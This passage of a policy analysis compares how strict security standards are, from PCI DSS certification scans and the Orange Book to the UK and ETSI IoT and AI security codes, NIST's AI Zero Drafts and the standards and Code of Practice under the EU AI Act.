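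Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested that complaint in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020). They built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect. The card industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before it could pass. They hired six commercial scanning services, four of them approved by the council. For each service, they fixed only the flaws it told them to fix until it certified the shop.

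The six services each found between 7 and 21 flaws. The four approved services issued certificates while between 7 and 18 of the 29 flaws remained, and the two unapproved services did so with 20 and 25 remaining. All six certified a shop that sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, and none reported either of the planted flaws that would let an attacker send commands to the database through a login page.

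Besides missing some flaws, the scanning services did not always act on those they found. Every service noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two required a fix. A stricter standard would not have helped here, because the other services did not apply the rule that already existed.

More expensive inspections were not much better. A service costing $495 a year used the same scanning system as one costing $2,995, and both found 17 flaws. Another, at $250, found 16, so a shop that only wanted the certificate had little reason to pay more.

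Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 live shopping sites for 17 flaws they could test for without disrupting the sites. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and 43% had two or more. The most common, on 63% of sites, was running other companies' scripts without checking them for tampering, which the researchers rated medium severity. More alarming flaws were rarer: 14% of sites sent sensitive information over unencrypted connections, 9% ran a vulnerable version of a remote-access program, 5% left a database port open, and none used a default database password.

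The 86% figure is therefore better evidence that certification was lax than that shops were in immediate danger. It also rests on the assumption that most of the sites had passed a scan, which the researchers could not confirm. But they left out 12 of the flaws a scanner could detect, so some sites that passed their check may have had other problems.

Large companies have trouble staying compliant too. Verizon reported that 55.4% of the organisations in its 2016 sample were fully compliant at an interim check, and that the share fell to 27.9% in 2019. Verizon sells PCI assessments, so it benefits when companies worry about compliance, and its clients are not a random sample. Still, the figures suggest that many firms let their controls slip between annual assessments. The retailer Target had passed as compliant before attackers stole the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

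### One requirement in three texts

The difference in stringency is clearest in how each text treats a known security flaw.

| Text | What it requires | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class B1 | Remove or neutralise every flaw found in testing, then test again | The government |
| NIST Framework, 2018 edition | Fix newly found vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks | The organisation |
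| PCI DSS | Install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of release | The card companies |

The Framework refers readers to a longer NIST catalogue for details, but the catalogue lets each organization set its own deadline for repairs ("organization-defined response times"). One company could choose ten days and another 300, and an inspector could hold each only to the deadline it chose.

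PCI DSS sets numerical requirements that an inspector can check. Merchants must patch critical vulnerabilities within one month, and the standard's scanning rules require them to fix any flaw that scores 4.0 or more on a common ten-point severity scale. But the one-month deadline depends partly on the merchant, which ranks vulnerabilities itself and could rank an inconvenient one below "critical". Version 4.0, from 2022, applied the deadline to high-severity vulnerabilities as well, but a 2024 revision limited it to critical ones again.

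The Orange Book's rule was strict before a product went on sale but offered much less protection afterwards. A rating covered only the version that evaluators had examined, so when a vendor repaired a flaw, customers could have to choose between the rated version and the safer one. This problem was tolerable when few people were looking for flaws, but it became serious when researchers started publishing them regularly.

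The NIST Framework has the broadest coverage. It includes staff, suppliers and recovery as well as software, while the Orange Book dealt mainly with access to information inside a computer system and PCI DSS deals with card data. The Framework may also last the longest, though partly because it makes few specific demands that could go out of date. PCI DSS needs revising more often, and not every revision improves security. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2016) records a July 2009 revision that restored a sentence deleted by mistake.

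Each text also lacked something that a strong security regime needs. RAND studied how AI developers could improve their security and, drawing on the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, identified four critical elements: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The Orange Book had demanding requirements and expert verification, but agencies seldom insisted on its higher classes. PCI DSS has requirements and a credible penalty, but verification is poor for most shops. The Framework has a capable institution behind it but leaves requirements, verification and enforcement to others.

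These texts cover different subjects, so they are not matched like Cheit's pairs. A requirement that suits an online shop might make no sense for a dam. PCI DSS is precise partly because its subject is narrow, which is consistent with Choi's view that software standards work best on well-defined tasks.

### Why the card companies could demand more

The card companies that wrote PCI DSS differ from the manufacturers on a typical standards committee because most of the cost of compliance falls on other businesses. When a shop leaks card numbers, thieves usually use them at other shops. Banks refund customers and replace cards, the other shops lose goods, and the card companies risk losing their customers' trust. If nobody held the shop that leaked the numbers responsible, it would bear only part of the loss, even though it could have prevented the leak.

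Suppose a security measure would cost shops $100 million a year and prevent $150 million of losses, only $30 million of which would fall on those shops. A committee of those shops would reject it. The card companies and their banks would accept it, since they would avoid much of the remaining loss and pay little of the cost. They could impose it because few shops can afford to refuse cards. PCI DSS, like the fire standards that insurers backed, is therefore poor evidence that firms will write strict rules for themselves.

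The same incentives can make a private standard too strict. If the measure prevented only $60 million of losses, it would cost more than it saved, but the card companies might still require it because shops would pay for it. An agency that had to justify its rule in court would find it harder to impose such a requirement.

The card companies also have little reason to protect people from harms that don't affect card payments. Under Ohio's law, a business that relies on PCI DSS for its legal defence must also follow another recognised framework, because a shop can protect its customers' card numbers well and still leak their home addresses or medical details.

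## What happens to a government draft inside a standards body?

The British government has written two cybersecurity codes, one for household devices that connect to the internet and one for AI systems, and given both to ETSI, the European standards body, to turn into standards. The codes and ETSI's texts are public, so anyone can see which requirements ETSI kept, dropped or tightened. NIST is trying a similar method for AI in the United States, but it had not handed over a draft by the end of July 2026.

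In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a firm can ignore and still claim to comply.

### The code for connected devices

The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) set out thirteen guidelines for "Internet of Things" (IoT) products such as smart cameras, baby monitors and door locks. Many of these products came with the same password on every unit, often "admin".

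The government drafted the code with outside help. A security specialist wrote the first version with the responsible ministry, according to the specialist's blog post, *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*. SAFECode, a software industry group that Lipner directed, also contributed guidance, according to Lipner's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*.

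Four months after the code came out, ETSI published it as a technical specification, a type of document that an ETSI committee can approve by itself. The specification, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2019), split the thirteen guidelines into 37 numbered provisions, ten of them mandatory, and stayed close to the government's wording.

ETSI then turned the specification into a European standard, EN 303 645, which national standards bodies had to approve by vote. The standard, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), has 68 provisions, 33 of them mandatory. The next table shows what happened to some of the main provisions in the British law that took effect in April 2024.

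| Provision | UK code, 2018 | ETSI, 2019 | ETSI, 2020 | UK law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No universal default passwords | Shall | Shall | Shall | Required |
| Give a public contact for reporting flaws | Shall | Shall | Shall, with response times | Required |
| Publish how long updates will last | Shall | Shall | Shall | Required, with an end date |
| Give reasons for that period | Shall | Shall | Dropped | No |
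| Supply updates promptly | Shall | Shall | Shall | No |
| Validate input data | Shall | Shall | Shall | No |
| Close unused network ports | Should | Should | Shall | No |
| Manage encryption keys securely | Should | Should | Shall | No |
| Let users erase data from the device | Should | Should | Shall | No |
| Act promptly on reported flaws | Should | Should | Should | No |
| Check software when the device starts | Should | Should | Should | No |
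| Block repeated password guesses | – | – | Shall, with exceptions | No |

None of the ten mandatory provisions of 2019 became a recommendation in 2020, and several recommendations became mandatory. ETSI also required manufacturers to record a justification for every recommendation they did not follow. Manufacturers do not have to publish this record, but an assessor or a retailer can ask for it.

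The text lost strength in less visible ways, most importantly through a narrower scope. The code and the 2019 specification covered both a device and its "associated services", such as the manufacturer's cloud storage. The 2020 standard covers the device and its communication with those services, but not the services themselves. Under the 2019 text, a camera company that kept customers' login details on its own servers had to store them securely there, but the 2020 text requires secure storage only on the camera. This gap is serious because a thief who breaks into one server may get every customer's details.

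Other duties disappeared from the numbered provisions. The code's supporting text specified that the update period "shall be made clear to a consumer when purchasing the product". In both ETSI texts, this became a remark that the consumer "expects" the period to be clear. The 2019 specification recommended anonymising the usage data that devices send back, but ETSI left the recommendation out in 2020.

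Some of the new requirements also have exceptions. Thirteen of the 33 mandatory provisions apply only under stated conditions, such as when a device uses passwords or has an update mechanism. Two of the thirteen, on blocking repeated password guesses and on having an update mechanism, exempt "constrained" devices, which have limited power, memory or battery life. This exemption is sensible for a window sensor, but the manufacturer initially judges whether its own product qualifies.

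### Default passwords and support periods

The password rule became looser in one respect and tighter in others. Under the code, every device password had to be unique, and no device could reset to a universal default. ETSI's 2020 text requires passwords to be unique to each device or chosen by the user "in any state other than the factory default". A camera can therefore leave the factory with the password "admin" if its owner has to replace it during set-up. This reduces security only slightly, since the camera is not yet in use.

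But a manufacturer could have met the code's literal wording by numbering its passwords "camera1", "camera2" and so on. These are unique, but an attacker who has seen one can guess the rest. ETSI closed this loophole by requiring manufacturers to generate pre-installed passwords in a way that reduces the risk of automated attacks. It also requires devices that are not constrained to make repeated guessing impracticable, for example by locking the account after a few failures. Without such a limit, an attacker who can try ten four-digit PINs a second will find the right one within 17 minutes, because there are only 10,000.

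The rule on support periods became simpler and mostly weaker. The code required manufacturers to publish the minimum time for which a device would receive updates, and their reasons for choosing it. The 2019 specification kept both duties for devices with updateable software, but the 2020 standard dropped the duty to give reasons. The loss was probably small, because a firm could have met that duty with a vague sentence about commercial practice. No version set a minimum length for the support period, so a company can comply with all of them while promising only one month of updates for a washing machine.

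The law then made the rule more precise. The UK government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) define the support period as one "with an end date". This removes the ambiguity in a phrase like "two years of updates", which could mean two years from the product's launch or from the day a customer bought it.

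The three legal duties come from the three guidelines that the code put first because they were likely to bring the largest short-term benefits, but the law took only part of each guideline. A firm must tell people how to report a flaw and when to expect a reply, but it doesn't have to fix the flaw. It must also announce how long it will provide updates, but it doesn't have to issue them promptly. The legal duties correspond to about four of ETSI's 33 mandatory provisions. Those few have much more force than the rest, since a firm that breaks the law risks a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

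A manufacturer can comply by meeting the matching provisions of EN 303 645, and the UK government now also accepts products that qualify under Singapore's labelling scheme. The regulations originally cited the June 2020 edition of the standard. ETSI published a newer edition, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), five months after the law took effect, which left the law citing an old edition almost immediately.

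### The AI security code

The government used the same route for AI, and this time ETSI changed almost nothing. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has thirteen principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. It covers attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious examples in a model's training data, but not what a model might do or help people to do. A developer could therefore follow it fully and still release a model that gives good advice on making weapons.

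ETSI completed TS 104 223, a specification based on the code, in April 2025, less than three months after the code appeared. On 8 December it adopted the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard's 72 provisions follow the code nearly word for word, and no "shall" became a "should" or the reverse. ETSI corrected some grammar, added cross-references and noted how the code's roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act. One definition still mentions "the voluntary Code", which suggests fairly light editing.

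ETSI's April 2025 specification listed 21 outside documents, including an ISO security standard and guidance from AI companies, as "necessary" for applying it. The European standard lists them as background that firms do not need for conformity. This change probably made little practical difference, because ETSI mainly cited the documents as further reading.

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". That is a higher share of requirements than in the device standard, but many of them leave the level of protection to the firm:

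- **Testing.** Developers must test every model for security before releasing it, but the standard sets no pass mark. Using independent testers is only a recommendation.
- **Theft of a model.** Where a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could be confidential, developers must protect them in a "proportionate" way. The standard does not say which attackers the protection should withstand.
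- **Known risks.** Organisations that run AI systems must apply controls that take account of cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance".
- **Updates.** Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but they do not have to.

As with other management-based requirements, an inspector could more easily check whether a firm had done these things than whether it had done them well.

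Several things may explain why the AI text changed so little. The government had written it in the "shall" and "should" style of a standard and had consulted the public for three months in 2024. Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each principle. The text may have been good enough already, but companies also have little reason to fight a standard that lets each of them apply its own risk tolerance. The device standard, which has more specific requirements, went through a three-month approval period, a revision and a separate two-month vote, while the AI standard passed after a single three-month period.

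EN 304 223 remains voluntary. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry in Estonia's national catalogue, lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard, so meeting the standard does not bring a presumption of conformity. Britain has not put it into law either. DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, promised in advance to rewrite its own code to mirror whatever ETSI produced. This let the committee decide what the government's guidance would say, though in this case the government gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it.

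### NIST's Zero Drafts

NIST announced its AI Standards Zero Drafts project in March 2025. A "zero draft" is a text that NIST prepares before a standards body begins work. As NIST describes the process, it proposes topics and asks outsiders which matter most. It then publishes an outline of each chosen topic, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. It submits the revised draft to a standards body as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard. NIST warns that the text will "likely still change" there.

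The project responds to complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help write them. These complaints are hard to address together. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 slide deck, lists the sources of comments as emails, listening sessions run by outside groups, a government working group and NIST's AI consortium. People can therefore contribute without paying to join a committee or attending years of meetings.

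NIST chose two topics, documentation and testing. It published its first full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), on 30 July 2026 and asked for comments by 16 September. The draft has templates that developers can fill in to describe a model or dataset to the public. ANSI notes in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) that the templates could help organisations that lack the resources to design their own. If many developers used them, buyers and researchers could compare models more easily. But NIST describes the templates as lists of items that "should or could" appear, so a developer that leaves an item blank has not broken a requirement.

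The testing document was still an outline at the end of July 2026. NIST (2025) presented it as a framework for designing tests suited to a particular system, and it will not concentrate on specific tests. A developer would set its own requirements and objectives and choose methods that fit them. A company that wanted to know whether its model could help someone break into a computer network would get advice on planning the evaluation, but no test to run and no score at which to hold the model back.

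This gap may reflect a division of labour. Although NIST's slides list testing methods and metrics among the subjects that urgently need standards and are ready for them, NIST says it adjusted its topics to avoid overlapping with existing projects. An ISO/IEC committee is already writing a series on testing AI, including two parts on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Neither zero draft contains a safety requirement that a committee could weaken. Like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, both leave the hard choices to the organisation that uses them.

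### What drafting first can achieve

A government draft can save a standards committee time. ETSI produced its two specifications within four months of receiving a government text, while ISO allows its committees up to 36 months. The real saving is smaller, because the government had already done some of the work. Counting from the start of the British consultation in May 2024, the AI standard took about 19 months. NIST took 16 months just to publish its first full draft. If it submitted that draft to ISO at the start of 2027, and the committee took half the time ISO allows, the standard would appear in mid-2028, by which time several new generations of AI models would have come out.

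A first draft also sets the starting point for negotiation, so committee members who dislike a clause have to argue for removing it instead of waiting for someone to propose it. All ten mandatory provisions in the device standard survived, which is consistent with this effect but does not prove it, because the committee might have written similar rules without the draft.

An agency that writes the first draft can choose among the texts a committee is willing to accept, but it cannot get a stricter one passed. In the earlier model of five firms, where four must agree, nothing stricter than 3 can pass. If the industry writes the first draft, the standard might start at 2 and stay there. An agency's draft of 3 could pass unchanged and leave everyone better protected. A draft of 6 would win only two votes and fail.

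A threat of law can strengthen a government's position inside a standards body. The British government began consulting on legislation for connected devices in May 2019, between the two versions of ETSI's standard, and the later version was much more demanding. Manufacturers may have tightened the standard because they expected the government to regulate anyway, or because they wanted one European text instead of several national ones. The published documents don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the government could have put its preferred requirements, such as the duty to give reasons, into law even if ETSI removed them. NIST has no such power over AI developers. If a committee weakens a zero draft, NIST can object and vote no, but it cannot impose its own version.

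Wider consultation has a similar weakness. Someone who emails NIST can influence the zero draft but has no vote if a committee later removes their suggestion. NIST has said it may use late comments in its own contributions to the committee's work, which would give outsiders an indirect voice at that stage.

### How to detect dilution

Counting each version's requirements is a poor test, because the rise from 10 to 33 in the device standard partly reflects how ETSI divided its sentences. For example, one provision in 2019 required firms to store credentials securely and banned fixed credentials in a device's software. ETSI split these into two provisions in 2020, which raised the total by one without adding a duty. The count also doesn't reflect the removal of cloud services, which affected many provisions without deleting any.

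A better method is to list every duty in the government's draft, check whether it appears in the final text, and note any change in who must comply, what counts as failure and who can check. Changing an item from "should" to "could" would weaken NIST's documentation draft, as would adding an exemption for anything a company considers commercially sensitive. Changes that would strengthen it include making an item mandatory, setting a deadline for publishing it, or requiring enough detail about a test for an outsider to repeat it.

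The committee's records would help explain the changes. ETSI may have dropped cloud services because manufacturers objected to the cost, or because its members thought a separate standard could cover them better. Only the first case would usually be called dilution, but in the second, customers would be equally exposed until someone wrote the separate standard.

Evidence about products matters most. Before the connected-device law took effect, the British technology ministry (DSIT) commissioned *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a study of how far manufacturers already complied. Repeating the study would show whether fewer devices now have default passwords and whether support periods have become longer or merely easier to find. A comparison with countries that use the same ETSI standard voluntarily would help separate the effect of the standard's text from the effect of the law.

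## How has reliance on standards bodies worked for Europe's AI Act?

The European Union gave its standards bodies a law, the AI Act, and a list of ten subjects, and left them to write the detail, whereas Britain gave ETSI finished codes to turn into standards. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024. By late October 2026, only one of the ten subjects had a finished standard, and the EU had postponed the rules that depend on the other nine.

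The EU has relied on standards bodies to supply the technical details for its product laws since 1985. The laws set "essential requirements", which state only the result a product must achieve. For example, a law on toys can forbid parts small enough to choke a young child, while a standard gives the dimensions of the cylinder used to test them.

The AI Act's "high-risk" systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*. The Act requires such systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, among other things, but doesn't explain how to measure accuracy or how much is enough. A provider that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers.

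The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including frontier AI. The Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice for these models, so the Act has produced two texts drafted in different ways.

### One standard in 41 months

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and don't write the text.

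| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends its request and sets a deadline of August 2025 |
| August 2025 | JTC 21 misses the second deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
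| 8 July 2026 | The EU amends the Act to postpone the high-risk rules |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the dates of the requests and deadlines. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert lists the dates for EN 18286.

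The Commission made its first request 14 months before the Act was published, so JTC 21 began work on requirements that legislators were still negotiating. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its 2025 review of the drafts had found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

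The Commission also decided against using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, which JTC 21 could have adopted. It judged the standard unsuitable because its purpose and its concept of "risk" differed from the Act's. JTC 21's replacement defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. The decision delayed the work, but it is a clear case of a regulator using its power to decide which standards are cited to stop industry relying on a text that didn't serve the law's purpose.

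By October 2025 the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. European standards normally go through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then a formal vote. Under the emergency measures, a standard that did well enough in the enquiry could skip the formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC would deal with the comments in the next edition.

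That saves months but weakens the enquiry. If a disability group spotted a gap in a draft standard on recruitment software, the standard might be published with the gap still in it, and the group might wait years for a revision. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission had described the enquiry as a chance for any stakeholder to influence the drafts. CEN and CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms.

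### The postponement

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and systems for assessing conformity. The EU published the amendment on 24 July, nine days before the original 2 August date.

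The EU could have applied the essential requirements on time instead of postponing them, because they are legally complete without standards. But small firms in particular would have faced broad duties with little guidance on how to meet them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and describes the amendment as a mostly cosmetic change that only gives the EU more time.

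The postponement also gave some of the companies whose experts sit on JTC 21 an extra 16 months to comply, because the committee had not finished the standards. This is not evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and many firms would rather have had the standards. But it sets an awkward precedent, because if a law's start date moves whenever its standards are late, a firm that expects compliance to be expensive has less reason to help finish them.

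### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 covers quality management systems, the procedures, records and responsibilities that companies use to make sure their products comply with the rules. This subject is more modest than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it introduces the standard as one that "changes everything." Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system.

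CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, would have required a provider to:

- list the legal requirements that apply to each AI system and write a strategy for meeting them;
- make a specific role responsible for overseeing risk management and approving measures to control risks;
- test each system before putting it on the market, under a written plan that another tester could reproduce;
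- check that software, data and services from suppliers meet the requirements;
- review the consequences of changes to the system, including unintended ones;
- tell the authorities when a system presents a risk, and correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply.

The clause on testing requires test plans to include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for deciding whether a system has passed, but it lets the provider choose them. Suppose two companies sell software for ranking job applicants, and each tests whether its software scores equally qualified men and women differently. One could allow an average gap of one point out of 100 and the other a gap of five. An auditor could hold each company to its own limit. To object to the five-point limit itself, the auditor would have to argue from the Act's general wording or from some other standard.

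This is still an improvement on "assess your system for bias", because a company that must write down a number can't decide after the test that whatever result it got was good enough. The draft was weaker on consulting affected people about fundamental rights, which it listed only as something providers "should consider". Its clauses on environmental harm were also only recommendations.

EN 18286 is therefore mainly a management-based standard, like much of ETSI's text on AI security. This comes from the Act, which asks for a management system, more than from any reluctance on the committee. The harder technical questions belong to the other nine subjects on the Commission's list:

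- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- keeping logs
- transparency for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

The European Parliament reported that the remaining standards were still in development as of October 2026. This also affects EN 18286, because its draft referred readers to the unfinished standards on risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity for much of the detail. A provider can already build the management system, but the standards that might define a safe enough product do not yet have legal force.

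When those standards arrive, the Commission can refuse to cite them. It plans to check whether each text allows arbitrary choices, whether its tests are reproducible, and whether it sets requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is a poor fit for a management standard, but it could significantly affect the standards on accuracy and robustness. A text that let each company choose its own test and limit would have trouble meeting all three criteria.

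### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it had identified on JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, worked for companies or consultancies. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was letting a private and unbalanced process produce rules with legal effect. It wanted the committee to publish its experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes.

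JTC 21 had meanwhile surveyed its own experts, and according to the European Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. This seems to conflict with Corporate Europe Observatory's figure, possibly because the two counts classified people differently. A self-employed consultant who advises technology companies would be a consultant in Corporate Europe Observatory's count but could call himself independent in JTC 21's survey. The survey also relied on what respondents chose to report.

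Outsiders can't settle the question, because the committee's membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part and who those people work for.

The Commission defended industry's role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. It also pointed out that groups outside large industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on standards for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that ANEC contributed to EN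 18286 from the start and expects it to strengthen safeguards against unsafe or misleading AI.

EU money makes this possible. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. These grants cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The groups can argue for changes, but the national standards bodies vote, so a headcount is a poor measure of influence. An engineer whose employer pays for 20 hours of drafting a week may also shape a text more than several members who attend only the main meetings.

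In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on secrecy. She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission maintained that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

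Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made non-binding suggestions for doing so.

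Her finding is a better response to the complaint about the Commission's supervision than to the complaint about influence. A final review can catch a standard that fails to cover a legal requirement. It is less likely to reveal that a committee considered and rejected a stricter limit, or who argued against it, unless the officials attending the meetings were present for that discussion.

### The power the Commission has not used

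The Commission doesn't have to wait for CEN and CENELEC indefinitely. Article 41 of the Act allows it to write "common specifications", which bring the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- they did not deal adequately with fundamental rights;
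- they did not comply with the request.

The Commission can adopt a common specification only if the Official Journal does not already cite a standard that covers the requirement and the Commission does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. If a suitable standard appears later, the Commission must withdraw the overlapping specification. A provider that does not follow a common specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

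The second of the four conditions has been met since April 2025, because JTC 21 missed its deadlines. Whether the Commission could have acted then depends on what counts as "a reasonable period", since the standards bodies kept promising that the texts would come soon. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

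Common specifications would have required officials to settle questions that had occupied JTC 21's experts for years, and firms might have had to change their systems when the standards replaced the specifications. Still, the Commission gave up a source of pressure when it announced, with the standards already late, that it had no plans for common specifications. Legislators then gave everyone more time. FERC, by contrast, set a 90-day deadline for its substation standard and got the text on time.

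The Commission wants to change the wider standards system. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that it has proposed a law to replace the 2012 regulation under which it requests and cites standards. OpenForum Europe, which published the article, welcomed the proposal.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, long before any standards committee could have written standards for them, so the Act provided for a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts, mostly academics, to chair the drafting groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the groups on severe risks. About a thousand companies, researchers, civil society groups and others could comment.

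The chairs began in September 2024, published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The safety and security chapter requires a developer to write a framework for managing severe risks and apply it throughout a model's life. Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. The developer must define risk levels in advance, preferably based on what a model can do, and explain which levels it will accept. If a model's risks are unacceptable,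 the developer must reduce them before going ahead, which may mean delaying or withdrawing the model.

Before releasing a model, the developer gives a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. In it, the developer describes the tests and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. Outside evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, and ten for a death.

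The Code names hazards, brings in outsiders and sets deadlines that an inspector can check. But it shares a weakness with EN 18286, which is that the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could find that their models give a novice the same amount of help with a biological weapon, and one could call the risk acceptable while the other held its model back. The AI Office can challenge the first developer's reasoning, but the Code sets no common threshold for it to apply.

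### Changes between the drafts

The best-known argument over the drafts was about which risks developers had to examine. The second draft made large-scale illegal discrimination one of the compulsory risks. The third, in March 2025, moved it, along with other risks to fundamental rights, to a list that developers could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that legislators had intended these assessments to be compulsory. Google and Meta, by contrast, criticised the drafts in early 2025 for demanding more than the Act did.

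The final text was a compromise. The list of compulsory risks stayed at four, but developers must also search systematically for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and treat any they identify in the same way. Developers can no longer ignore these other risks, though they have considerable freedom to conclude that they found nothing serious.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this process too, because the model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants didn't. The workshops had a practical purpose, since these companies knew most about testing the models, but they also gave the companies more opportunity to argue for looser wording. Anyone can at least compare the published drafts and see where the text changed, which is much harder when a committee's working papers are confidential.

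### Signatures and enforcement

Companies could not vote on the Code but could refuse to sign it. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still meet the same legal duties under the Act and show the AI Office how it does so, without the Code as a ready-made method. The Act also let the Commission impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Both provisions weakened the companies' bargaining position, because a developer that rejected the Code would still be regulated.

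The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It had promised to treat signatories that fell short of some commitments as acting in good faith for the first year. Its first case under the EU's law on online platforms, against X, took about two years from opening to a fine. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to show how strictly the Commission will interpret the Code's more flexible passages.

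The Code's legal status is also unsettled. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 into possible discrepancies between the Code and the Commission's guidelines. She also asked how the Commission was deciding whether to give the Code "general validity" across the EU through a formal legal act.

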